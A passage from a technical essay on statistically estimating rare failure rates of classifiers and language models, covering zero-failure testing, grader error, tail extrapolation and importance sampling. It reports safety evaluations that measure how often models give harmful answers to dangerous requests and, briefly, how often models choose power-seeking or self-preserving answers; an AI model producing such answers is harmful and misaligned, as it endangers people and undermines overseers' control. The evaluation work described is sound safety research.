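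This rule often rejects good systems. Suppose a regulator wants evidence that p_γ at γ = 0 is below one in a million, and asks for three million tests without a failure. The toy classifier's failure rate is 3.5 times lower than the limit, but it still has a 58% chance of failing at least once. If the regulator allows one failure, the test has to grow to 4.7 million samples, and the classifier's chance of passing rises from 42% to 61%. The regulator has to fix the allowance in advance, because a developer who extends the test after every failure until the numbers look good loses the 95% guarantee. Planning to test until a chosen number of failures has occurred is legitimate, and Bai and Lam give the exact interval for it.

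### Testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates

Software engineers ran into these limits long before anyone wanted to test neural networks. The most quoted requirement is that civil aircraft should have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of flight. Even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

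In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to test such software. If the probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission, the average time to a failure is 10¹⁰ hours. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would take 114 years on average to produce the first failure, and one failure is far too few for a good estimate. They add that cost rarely allows more than ten copies, which raises the average wait to 114,000 years.

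Littlewood and Strigini consider a system that has run for t₀ hours without a failure, and an observer who had no prior opinion about its failure rate. The observer should give the system a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without a failure. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the probability of another 1,000 is therefore only one half. The same reasoning applies to a count of inputs. If a classifier labels 10,000 test images correctly and then has to label ten million in use, the observer should put the chance of no errors at about one in a thousand.

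An observer with strong prior beliefs can reach stronger conclusions, but these come mostly from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants to end up with even odds that it will run for a million hours without failing must essentially have given it those odds before testing. They consider other evidence that could justify such a belief, including the development team's record and proofs about the design, and conclude that each source adds only a little.

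Repairing each failure as it appears doesn't solve the problem either. In data they give from testing a command and control system, total testing time rose about 12-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, while the average time to the next failure rose about 3.6-fold, from 289 to 1,054. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later repairs improve reliability less. A repair can also introduce a new fault. This is a serious worry for a classifier, because retraining it on its failures can change its margin on every other input, so the tests it passed earlier are only weak evidence about the retrained classifier.

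Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same statistics to self-driving cars. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reported that a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that it causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This is the 3/N rule with miles in place of inputs. Measuring that rate to within 10% would take about 100 deaths, and so about nine billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that the fleets of the time would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive these distances.

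IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing of software at its strictest safety level. But according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, another part of the standard recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate through statistical testing.

These arguments are weaker for some classifiers than for aircraft. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing takes far less time when a system receives inputs rarely and testers can run them quickly. If a program gets one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to see a failure at their target falls to 16 days. They think few real-time systems are like this, but a classifier that reads medical scans might be. Littlewood and Strigini give an example of an extremely reliable system, American telephone switches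 that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. Operators could confirm this from the records of the very many copies in use, but it is hard to establish such a figure before a system is deployed.

Besides running the program, the tester needs inputs that follow P0. Butler and Finelli add that someone has to check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing the answer.

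### When the grader makes mistakes

The grader is whoever decides which outcomes are failures. For a classifier it is usually the person who wrote the labels, and for a chatbot it is often another language model. Let the grader catch a real failure with probability s, and wrongly flag a safe case with probability a, the false alarm rate. The fraction of cases flagged is then

q = s × p + a × (1 − p),

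and solving for p gives the standard correction, which epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

p = (q − a)/(s − a)

The correction works well when the failure probability p is larger than the grader's false alarm rate a, or close to it. Suppose the grader flags 3% of cases, catches 90% of real failures and has a false alarm rate of 1%. The corrected failure probability is (0.03 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01), or about 2.2%.

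Now suppose the true failure rate p is one in a million, and the grader catches every failure but wrongly flags one safe case in a thousand. A million tests produce about 1,000 false alarms and one real failure. The number of false alarms has a standard deviation of about 32 between runs of a million tests, so one real failure is too few to detect. Even if we knew the false alarm rate exactly, estimating p to within 10% would take 100 billion samples, compared with 100 million for a perfect grader.

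In practice, nobody knows the false alarm rate exactly. If a careful expert checks 10,000 safe cases and finds that the grader flagged ten, the exact confidence interval for the false alarm rate runs from 0.0005 to 0.0018. The width of that interval is more than 1,000 times the true failure probability. Checking more cases would narrow the interval, but the correction also requires the false alarm rate to be the same in the test as in the checked cases. If it is 0.00101 in one and 0.00100 in the other, the corrected estimate is off by 10⁻⁵, ten times the true failure probability.

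Missed failures distort the estimate less. A grader that misses 20% of them makes the estimate 20% too low, which is a small error for a rare event.

Having a second grader re-examine every flagged case, 1,000 per million in this example, helps a great deal if that grader is much more careful than the first. If the second grader is only as good, and the two make mistakes independently, about one false alarm per million cases passes both graders, as many as there are real failures. Independence is doubtful, though, because hard cases probably mislead both graders in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program, and the versions failed together more often than chance would predict because some inputs are hard for everyone. Re-examining flagged cases also can't find the failures that the first grader missed. Finding those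 means searching all the other cases, where failures are even rarer.

The margin can help find wrong labels. If an input to the toy classifier at X = 0 is wrongly labeled as the nearest rival class, its computed margin is −5, whereas real failures have an average margin of −0.19, so it makes sense to check the labels with the most negative margins first. This works only for classifiers that are rarely wrong with high confidence, and confident errors are often the most important.

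Grader error affects current work on language models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Another model graded the answers, and the researchers counted scores of at least 0.75 out of 1 as harmful. When the models always chose the most likely next token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

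Counting the requests that get at least one harmful answer in 10,000 is very sensitive to false alarms. If a model never gave a harmful answer but the grader wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, the grader would still flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests. If the false alarm rate were the same for all requests and all models, it could be at most about 2 in 100,000, because a higher rate would have pushed Olmo's share of flagged requests above 17.9%. In that case, false alarms could explain at most 18 of Llama's 74 points. The rate probably differs between models, since a flat refusal is easier to grade than a long, evasive answer, so 74% is an uncertain estimate of Llama's true share.

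### Extrapolating from near misses

The classic arguments use only whether each test passed or failed. Littlewood and Strigini explain that these arguments can't use more because a small change in the input can make software fail suddenly, and there is usually no measurable stress that brings a program gradually closer to failure. A classifier's margin, at least some of the time, does measure how close it is to failing. A thousand tests with no failures but many margins just above zero are more worrying than a thousand with no margin below 3.

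Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values, offers a way to use the near misses. Choose a threshold u that is high enough for a fair number of margins to fall below it, and call the distance u − f(x) the shortfall. For a wide class of distributions, the shortfalls approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution when u is far enough out in the tail. Among the inputs with a margin below u, the probability of a shortfall greater than y is then

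(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ (sigma) sets the scale and ξ (xi) sets the shape. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail. When ξ is positive, the tail is heavier, so extreme shortfalls are more common. When ξ is negative, the shortfall cannot exceed σ/|ξ|.

To fit the model, the tester estimates p_u as the fraction of margins below u, then chooses σ and ξ. The usual choice is the pair that makes the observed shortfalls most probable, and a simpler one is the pair that reproduces their mean and variance. The estimated failure probability is p_u multiplied by the formula above with y = u − γ. This estimate depends on the assumption that the tail follows the model from u down to γ, where there may be no data.

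With ξ fixed at zero, the logarithm of p_γ is a straight line in γ, so two points determine it. For the toy classifier, p_γ drops by a factor of 16.9 from γ = 3 to γ = 2. Two more drops of the same size give 4.75 × 10⁻⁶ at γ = 0, which is about 17 times too high because the real curve gets steeper as γ falls.

Letting ξ vary is meant to fix this. The table compares the two approaches, each with two starting points. All four forecasts use exact probabilities, means and variances, as if the tester had unlimited data. That data covers all shortfalls below u for the Pareto model, and margins above the lowest threshold used for the other approach.

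| Method | Forecast at γ = 0 | Compared with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Line through γ = 3 and γ = 2 | 4.75 × 10⁻⁶ | 17 times too high |
| Line through γ = 2 and γ = 1 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.6 times too high |
| Generalised Pareto, u = 3 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 22 times too low |
| Generalised Pareto, u = 2 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 times too low |

With u = 3, the more flexible model is less accurate than the line and underestimates the failure rate. Its fitted ξ is −0.11, which implies that no margin can be below −0.78. With u = 2 it is very accurate. But a test of 10,000 inputs has only 13 or 14 margins below 2, compared with about 228 below 3, and that is too few to fit two parameters with any confidence. Real testers have to choose u without knowing the right answer. Bai and Lam warn that such tuning choices can affect both the accuracy of extreme value methods and the reliability of their stated uncertainty.

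A second problem is that near misses may be unrelated to the worst failures. Suppose one input in 10,000 is of a type that the toy classifier always gets wrong, such as a traffic light covered in snow. The failure probability at γ = 0 rises to 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, 350 times what it was. A test with 5,000 inputs has a 61% chance of containing none of these inputs. In that case, the line through γ = 3 and γ = 2 would still give an estimate of roughly 4.75 × 10⁻⁶, which is now 21 times too low.

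### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Jones and colleagues used this kind of extrapolation to forecast, from a much smaller evaluation, the worst queries a language model would meet in use. They start from each query's elicitation probability, its chance of getting a bad answer. A query has this probability even if the model refuses it every time in a test, so a test with no harmful answers still contains information.

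They convert the elicitation probability e into a score. With the sign reversed so that higher is safer, the score is f = ln(−ln e), which is 2.6 for e = 10⁻⁶, 1.9 for e = 10⁻³ and −0.4 for e = 0.5. They then assume that ln p_γ is linear in γ for low values of this score, fit a line through the ten most dangerous queries in the evaluation and extend it. This is the generalised Pareto model with ξ fixed at zero.

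For example, suppose that the top one in 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ or more, and the top one in 1,000 has 10⁻³ or more. On the line through these two points, each further tenfold increase in the number of queries halves −ln e, so e becomes its square root. The most dangerous query in 10,000 would have an elicitation probability of about 0.03, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 0.18. So a developer whose worst observed query produces a harmful answer one time in a thousand could still forecast a query that produces one almost one time in five.

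In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote 100,000 queries seeking instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For most tests, the researchers computed the probability of one specific harmful answer or keyword directly from the model. This takes little compute and needs no grader, but it misses harmful answers that are worded differently. They then fitted the line on 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

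The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a baseline that fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the most extreme ones. If the 72% and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, though, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

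When no query in the evaluation exceeded a given elicitation probability, the baseline was much worse than the line at forecasting how often queries would exceed it. The baseline's average error was between 3.3 and 4.0 orders of magnitude, compared with about 0.8 for the line. The line was also less likely to give false reassurance by forecasting too low a value for the highest elicitation probability, which it did in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the baseline.

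In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each answer contained a keyword specific to the substance. Their forecasts of whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time. In another experiment, with 100,000 different system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), they forecast how likely the model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, with an average absolute error of 0.05.

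Jones and colleagues extrapolated only the number of queries. The queries in the evaluation and in the simulated deployment came from the same distribution, and nobody adapted them after seeing the model's answers. In the forecasts of the highest elicitation probability, the largest extrapolation was by a factor of less than 1,000. They believe that the method would extend to billions of queries, since this requires only a slightly longer line on a logarithmic plot. The toy case gives reason to doubt this, because a small departure from a straight line causes a larger error the further the line is extended.

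*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) later reported a less favourable test. It applied the method to prompts from real users that had been marked as toxic, and scored each prompt by the probability that the model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example chosen to illustrate a large error, 250 prompts were used to forecast the highest score among 2,050 others for the small model Qwen3-0.6B, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

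Their analysis separates three causes of forecast error. Fitting a line to the ten most extreme points tends to give forecasts that are slightly too high, because the most extreme query in a sample is on average rarer than its plotted position implies. This is consistent with Jones and colleagues' finding that their forecasts were usually a little high. Curvature in the tail makes forecasts too high if the tail is lighter than exponential, like the toy classifier's, and too low if it is heavier. Finally, forecasts can be far too low when the evaluation happens to miss a rare and dangerous kind of input, such as the snow-covered traffic lights.

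Better curve fitting can't solve the last problem, because no method that uses only common inputs can predict a model's scores on rare ones if the common scores carry little information about them. Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment, and train the model so that the line fitted to the evaluation set also fits the deployment, while blocking changes that would make any input riskier. In a game where a language model has to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced it by a median factor of 3.3. The training uses only inputs from the large set, so a kind of input too rare to appear there could still make the forecast badly wrong.

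Importance sampling deliberately draws inputs or answers that are likely to fail, so it could reveal such cases directly if it samples from the right region. Schwarzer and Niekum prefer extrapolation partly because causing many severe failures on purpose can be dangerous, even in a test. This objection has little force for a classifier that reads stored images, because a failure during testing harms nobody.

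## How does importance sampling speed up the estimate?

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are common, then weights each failure to correct for the change. On the toy classifier, whose margin is 5 + X, about 570 draws measure the failure probability at γ = 0 with a 10% error, while naive Monte Carlo needs 350 million. The reduction in draws depends on the distribution chosen, and a poor choice can give an estimate that is badly wrong but looks precise. The statistician Art Owen calls importance sampling "the hardest variance reduction method to use well" (quoted in Lorek, Nowak and colleagues, 2026, *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*).

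### Weighting the failures

The distribution that supplies the draws is the proposal distribution. Write q(x) for its density at x and p₀(x) for the density of P0. The weight of an input is the density ratio w(x) = p₀(x)/q(x). The tester draws N inputs from the proposal, computes their margins and reports

(1/N) × (sum of w(x) over the draws with f(x) < γ).

This estimate is right on average. A failing input that is drawn 1,000 times as often under the proposal as under P0 gets a weight of 1/1,000, so the two effects cancel. The average contribution of a draw is the integral of w(x)q(x) over the failing inputs, which equals p_γ because w(x)q(x) = p₀(x).

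The importance sampling estimate is unbiased only if the proposal can produce every failing input that P0 can produce. If it cannot produce some of them, the estimate is too low on average by the probability of those inputs under P0, as Wang, Katsevich and Tong (2026) show in *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events*. More draws from the same proposal do not reduce this bias.

For the toy classifier, let the proposal be a normal distribution with mean −5 and standard deviation 1, so that half of its draws fail on average. The weight of a draw x is e^(5x + 12.5), which is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ at x = −5 and 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ at x = −6. Suppose the first four draws are −4.6, −5.1, −5.8 and −4.3. The inputs −4.6 and −4.3 are safe and count as zero. The weights of −5.1 and −5.8 are 2.26 × 10⁻⁶ and 0.07 × 10⁻⁶, and a quarter of their sum is 5.8 × 10⁻⁷. This estimate is about twice the true value of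 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, whereas four draws from the original distribution would almost certainly give an estimate of 0.

The number of draws needed depends on the variance of one draw's contribution to the estimate. The contribution has mean p_γ, and its mean square is the integral of p₀(x)²/q(x) over the failing inputs, so its variance is that integral minus p_γ². Dividing the variance by p_γ² gives the relative variance. The relative error of an estimate from N draws is the square root of (relative variance)/N.

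In the toy case the mean square is e²⁵ times the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −10. This product is 5.49 × 10⁻¹³, or 6.7 times p_γ². The relative variance is therefore 5.7, and reaching a 10% relative error takes 5.7/0.01 = 570 draws. For naive Monte Carlo the relative variance is (1 − p_γ)/p_γ, about 3.5 million.

The best possible proposal is P0 restricted to the failures, with density p₀(x)/p_γ on failing inputs and zero elsewhere. Every draw from it has weight p_γ, so a single draw gives the exact answer. Nobody can use this proposal directly, because computing its weights requires knowing p_γ, so practical methods try to approximate it. Wang and colleagues show that the relative variance of one draw equals the chi-squared divergence of the ideal proposal from the one used. This divergence is the average, over the actual proposal, of (r − 1)², where r is the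 ratio of the ideal density to the actual one, and it is zero only if the two proposals match.

### The cross-entropy method

The proposal with mean −5 is an exponential tilt of P0. Tilting a distribution means multiplying its density by e^(sx) for some number s and rescaling the result so that the total probability is 1. A negative s makes low inputs more common. Tilting a standard normal distribution moves its mean to s without changing its spread, so s = −5 gives the proposal above. Tilting other distributions can also change their spread. For example, tilting an exponential distribution with mean 1 by s = 1/2 gives an exponential distribution with mean 2 and twice the spread.

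The right tilt is obvious in the toy case because the failures are known to begin at −5. The cross-entropy method finds a proposal when the tester can only run the classifier and look at margins:

1. Choose a family of distributions, such as all normal distributions with standard deviation 1.
2. Draw a batch from the current proposal, which at the start is P0, and find the temporary threshold below which the lowest 10% of margins fall.
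3. Choose the member of the family that best fits these low-margin inputs, weighting each one by the ratio of its density under P0 to its density under the current proposal.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the temporary threshold reaches γ, then fit once more at γ and estimate p_γ from fresh draws.

With unlimited draws per round, the toy classifier needs four rounds:

| Round | Mean of the proposal | Temporary threshold | Mean after fitting |
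|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.72 | −1.76 |
| 2 | −1.76 | 1.96 | −3.32 |
| 3 | −3.32 | 0.40 | −4.80 |
| 4 | −4.80 | 0 | −5.19 |

The final mean of −5.19 is the average of all failing inputs under P0, and a proposal with this mean again gives a relative variance of 5.7. The method is named after its fitting step, which minimizes the KL divergence from the ideal proposal over the family.

A small KL divergence does not guarantee a small variance. Lorek and colleagues show this with the mirror image of the toy case at γ = 1, where failure means X > 4. Fitting only the proposal's mean gives 4.23, which works well. Fitting the variance too gives a variance of 0.047, because the failing inputs are concentrated just above 4. The weights then grow so fast with x that their variance is infinite. Their mean square is an integral of p₀(x)²/q(x), which for a standard normal P0 and a normal proposal with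 variance σ² behaves like e^(−x² + x²/(2σ²)) for large x. This shrinks as x grows only if σ² is above 1/2.

How much this matters depends on the problem. In one dimension, very few failures lie far out, so an estimate from a few hundred draws may be quite good despite its infinite variance. On harder problems, the fitted proposal can collapse. Lorek and colleagues tested a version of the method without safeguards on seven problems, using a mixture of 16 normal distributions as the proposal. On five of them, it returned zero or an invalid number in at least 19 of 20 runs.

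To fix this, they required every normal distribution in the mixture to have more than half the variance of P0 in every direction, which makes the variance of the estimate finite whatever the shape of the failure region. They also changed the procedure so that the early rounds ignore the weights and only spread the proposal over the failure region, with a weighted fit afterwards. The constrained version did not fail in any run. The guarantee holds only when P0 is normal, and they point out that a finite variance may still be large.

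One of the seven problems shows that estimates can agree closely between runs and still be inaccurate. This problem adds random noise in 62 dimensions to the parameters of ResNet-18, an image classifier, and defines a failure as a loss above a fixed limit. With 100,000 evaluations per run, one constrained version's estimates varied by only 0.7% over 20 runs, but on average they were about 5% away from the reference value of 6.0 × 10⁻⁵. The reference came from 50 million ordinary samples, so its error should be about 2%. The proposal may not have covered a small part of the failure region, although random error in the reference could also explain part of the gap.

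### Failures of weaker systems

The early rounds of the cross-entropy method use low margins to guide the search toward failures. If low margins don't lead to failures, the failures of a less reliable system may be used instead. Uesato and colleagues did this with the failure predictor they had trained on weaker versions of an agent. The predictor sped up the search for single failures and also gave them a proposal distribution for estimating the failure probability.

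In their setting, unlike in the toy case, the same starting condition x can lead to failure on one run and success on the next. If r(x) is the chance of failure from x, the proposal with the lowest variance has a density proportional to p₀(x) × √r(x). The tester does not know r(x) and uses the predictor's output instead. An inaccurate prediction makes the estimate less precise but leaves it right on average, as long as the proposal gives positive density to every starting condition that can lead to failure.

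A version of the toy case shows how much a weak system can help. Suppose an earlier classifier had margin 3 + X. It fails once in 740 inputs, so 100,000 ordinary draws produce about 135 failures, with an average X of −3.28. Only about 4% of draws from a normal proposal with mean −3.28 fall below −5, where the current classifier fails, but the relative variance is 34, so a 10% error takes about 3,400 draws instead of 350 million. The approach assumes that the strong system fails where the weak one did. If training removed the old failures and introduced a new kind, the predictor would direct testing to the wrong inputs.

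### Dominating points

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, use the classifier's internal structure instead of learning from samples. They assume that P0 is normal and search for the most likely failure input, which for independent inputs of equal variance is the failing input nearest the mean. Suppose the proposal is P0 shifted so that its mean is this point, and a plane passes through the point at right angles to the line joining it to the original mean. Every failure beyond the plane then has a weight no larger than the weight at the point itself, but a failure on the original mean's side can have an enormous weight.

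So one centre may not be enough. Their algorithm finds the most likely failure, sets aside everything beyond its plane, and looks for the most likely failure among the remaining inputs. It repeats this until no failures remain. The failures it finds this way are the dominating points, and the proposal is an equal mixture of copies of P0, one centred on each point.

Each search is an optimisation problem. Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A 0-or-1 variable can record which case applies to each unit, and once these variables are fixed, the network is a linear function of its input. Finding the most likely failure therefore means minimising a squared distance under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1. Standard solvers handle such mixed integer programs. For a random forest, which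 averages the outputs of many decision trees, the 0-or-1 variables record which way the input goes at each split. The number of variables grows in proportion to the size of the model, but solving time may grow much faster, as it does for formal verification.

Bai and colleagues prove that if the mixture includes all the dominating points, the mean square of the weights divided by p_γ² grows at most polynomially as the threshold becomes more extreme. Under the same conditions, the number of ordinary draws needed grows exponentially. In the toy case, if failures began at X = −10 instead of −5, the failure probability would be 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴. Naive Monte Carlo would then need about 10²⁵ draws for a 10% error, compared with about 1,200 for a proposal with mean −10.

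The method was tested on telescope images, each described by ten numbers, which a classifier sorts into gamma rays and background. The test added normal noise to one correctly classified image and estimated how often the prediction changed. The search found 53 dominating points for a forest of ten trees and 217 for a network with two hidden layers of 20 units. With 50,000 draws per estimate, the confidence intervals were narrow. These intervals are more trustworthy than narrow intervals in most experiments because the search had already covered the whole failure region. But the network is very small, and modern image classifiers have far too many hidden units for this kind of search to be practical.

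Some failure regions have no finite list of dominating points. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that fails whenever its input lies outside a five-dimensional ball, so every point on the ball's surface is a dominating point.

### Matching the shape of the failure region

A normal proposal centred on the boundary of the failure region spends half its samples on safe inputs. GeoIS, a method from Wang and colleagues, uses a proposal closer to the ideal one. Near the most likely failure, failing inputs are approximately normally distributed along the boundary, and their depth beyond it is approximately exponentially distributed.

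In the toy case the boundary is a single point, so only the depth y past it matters. We can draw X as −5 − y, where y is an exponential variable with mean 0.2. Every draw now fails, and its weight is 2.97 × 10⁻⁷ × e^(−y²/2). Since y is usually small, the weights are nearly equal, and the relative variance drops from 5.7 to 0.005. An estimate from one draw has a typical error of 7%.

Real boundaries are curved, and GeoIS approximates them with a quadratic function, so some failures can fall on the supposedly safe side. To keep the estimate right on average, GeoIS draws a fraction of its inputs from that side. If that fraction were 10% in the toy case, reaching a 10% error would take 12 draws instead of one. Wang and colleagues report relative variances up to several orders of magnitude lower than with normal proposals, in tests that include a portfolio-loss model and a physical diffusion problem.

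Their theory requires a normal P0, a smooth boundary and a single most likely failure. A ReLU network's boundary is made of flat pieces, and the most likely failure may lie on a crease between them, where a quadratic approximation is not valid. The theory also doesn't cover a simple variant of the toy classifier without a single most likely failure.

### Failure regions that the proposal misses

Let the margin be f(X) = 5 − |X|, so that the classifier fails both below −5 and above 5. The true failure probability doubles to 5.73 × 10⁻⁷. A tester who knows only about the failures below −5 uses the normal proposal with mean −5. Each draw has a 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ chance of landing above 5, so in practice none does. The 570 draws give about 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, half the true value, yet the error estimated from the variation among their weights is only 10%.

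In theory the estimate is still right on average, because about once in 10²³ draws an input above 5 appears with a weight of at least 10¹⁶, which makes up for all the estimates that were too low. The true relative variance is about 10²³ per draw, compared with 1.7 million for naive Monte Carlo. The tester can't detect this from the sample, which in practice will never contain such a draw.

The size of the mistake depends on how much failure probability lies on the side the tester missed. With the same proposal, the same 570 draws and the same apparent error of 10%, the result is about 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ in all four of these cases:

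| The classifier fails when | True failure probability | The reported value is |
|---|---|---|
| X < −5 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | correct |
| X < −5 or X > 6 | 2.88 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.3% too low |
| X < −5 or X > 5 | 5.73 × 10⁻⁷ | half the true value |
| X < −5 or X > 4 | 3.20 × 10⁻⁵ | 110 times too low |

Arief and colleagues prove in general that when failures lie on both sides and the proposal is centred on one side, the estimate comes out close to the probability of that side alone, and the error calculated from the sample stays small. In their two-dimensional example with two dominating points and failure probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁴, the cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one of the points. Its estimates were about 50% too low, while its reported relative error was mostly below 5%. A mixture of two normal distributions gave accurate estimates, but choosing two requires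 knowing, or guessing, that there are two regions.

In *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue that people worry too much about missed regions. In the second row of the table, the true relative variance is also about 10²³, which makes the proposal useless by the usual standard, yet the estimate is off by only 0.3% because almost no failures lie above 6. They prove that, under standard conditions, a proposal centred only on the most important dominating points gives an accurate estimate with high probability, as long as the sample isn't astronomically large. This is useful when finding all the dominating points would take too long.

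The argument holds for regions known to be minor. A tester who stops after finding one region can't tell which row of the table applies. Bai and colleagues present their standard as a complement to the usual one, and consider it safer to include every dominating point when finding them all is feasible.

Defensive importance sampling is a common precaution that draws a fixed share of the inputs from P0 itself. If the share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10. In the case with failures above 5, the relative variance falls from 10²³ to about 9 million. That is still five times that of naive Monte Carlo, and on average only one draw in 35 million lands above 5. A smaller test would miss those failures and give half the true value, as before.

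Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, use a similar mixture when each test is so expensive that only a few hundred runs are possible. They fit a Gaussian process to the results, a statistical model that predicts the score at untested inputs and the uncertainty of each prediction. The model can therefore estimate how likely each input is to fail. The proposal favours inputs that are both common under P0 and likely to fail according to the model. The tester runs the system on draws from this proposal, updates the model and repeats.

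Earlier methods often used separate runs to fit the model and to compute the estimate. Here every run does both, and the final estimate weights all draws by the average of all the proposals so far. A share of the draws comes from P0, so that testing eventually covers the whole input space. Renganathan and Booth prove that the proposal converges to the ideal one as the number of runs grows. They criticise an earlier method without this exploration because it could permanently miss isolated failures. But convergence in the limit doesn't guarantee good coverage after 300 runs, which may all miss a small failure region if the model confidently predicts that the inputs around it are safe.

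### An upper bound from safe inputs

To address the problem of missed regions, Arief and colleagues' Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation (Deep-PrAE) estimates an upper bound on the failure probability instead of the probability itself. The bound comes from a set of inputs that contains every failure and, unavoidably, some safe inputs.

Finding such a set requires an assumption, which they call orthogonal monotonicity, that if an input fails, every input at least as extreme in all its coordinates also fails. For a car following another, the coordinates might be how hard the lead car brakes and how close it is. If the following car crashes in one situation, it should also crash when the lead car is closer and brakes harder.

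The assumption implies that every input less extreme than a safe one is also safe. Each safe test therefore shows that a rectangle of inputs is safe, with one corner at the origin and the opposite corner at the tested input. Only inputs outside these rectangles can fail, so the probability of landing outside them is an upper bound on p_γ. In the toy case, one safe test at X = −4.7 shows that every input between −4.7 and 0 is safe. Failures on that side must then lie below −4.7, so the bound there is 1.30 × 10⁻⁶, 4.5 times the true value. A safe test at −4.95 would lower the bound to 1.3 times the true value.

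The union of many rectangles has a jagged edge, and each corner adds a dominating point. Extra dominating points can increase the number of draws needed. If nine out of ten mixture components are in useless places, the mean square of the weights is ten times as large, and the toy classifier needs about 6,600 draws instead of 570. Deep-PrAE therefore trains a neural network to separate failing test results from safe ones, which gives a smoother edge. It then lowers the network's cut-off for predicting failure until every input predicted safe lies inside the cleared rectangles. Mixed integer programming finds the dominating points of the predicted failure region, and importance sampling estimates the region's probability.

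As long as the assumption is true, the set contains every failure even if the network is inaccurate. A poor network only makes the bound looser. In the two-dimensional example, the jagged edge led to 64 dominating points and the smoothed edge led to two, and the smoothed bound was up to 100 times tighter. The test results used to train the network came from the same single-normal cross-entropy method that had underestimated the failure probability by half.

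The two-sided toy case shows why the bound is safer than an estimate. If all the tests were below zero, no safe result would have ruled out any positive input, so every positive input would stay in the set and the bound would be at least 0.5. A bound that high is useless as a measure of risk, but nobody would take it as evidence of safety, and it gives the tester a reason to try positive inputs.

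The assumption is plausible for some physical systems but doubtful for image classifiers. If one pattern of noise changes a photograph's classification, a stronger version may not, because more noise in some pixels can push the scores back towards the right class. Mixed integer programming also limits the size of network the method can handle, but this limit applies only to the network the tester trains, which the tester can keep small, and not to the system under test.

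### Many dimensions and the effective sample size

The weight of an input with d independent coordinates is the product of d density ratios, one for each coordinate. Small mismatches between the proposal and P0 in each coordinate can therefore multiply into large differences between weights.

Suppose the toy classifier receives many other standard normal numbers besides X, none of which affects the margin. The tester estimates the mean of the failing inputs from 100 examples and centres the proposal there. Each irrelevant coordinate has a true mean of 0, but its estimate is off by about 0.1. An offset of δ in one coordinate multiplies the mean square of the weights by e^(δ²), which is only 1.01 for δ = 0.1. These factors multiply across coordinates, so the total is about 2.7 for 100 irrelevant coordinates and about 22,000 for 1,000. Beyond roughly 1,300 irrelevant coordinates, importance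 sampling is worse than naive Monte Carlo, and a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates.

When this happens, a handful of draws carry almost all the total weight and the rest contribute next to nothing. This is called weight degeneracy. The usual measure of it is the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

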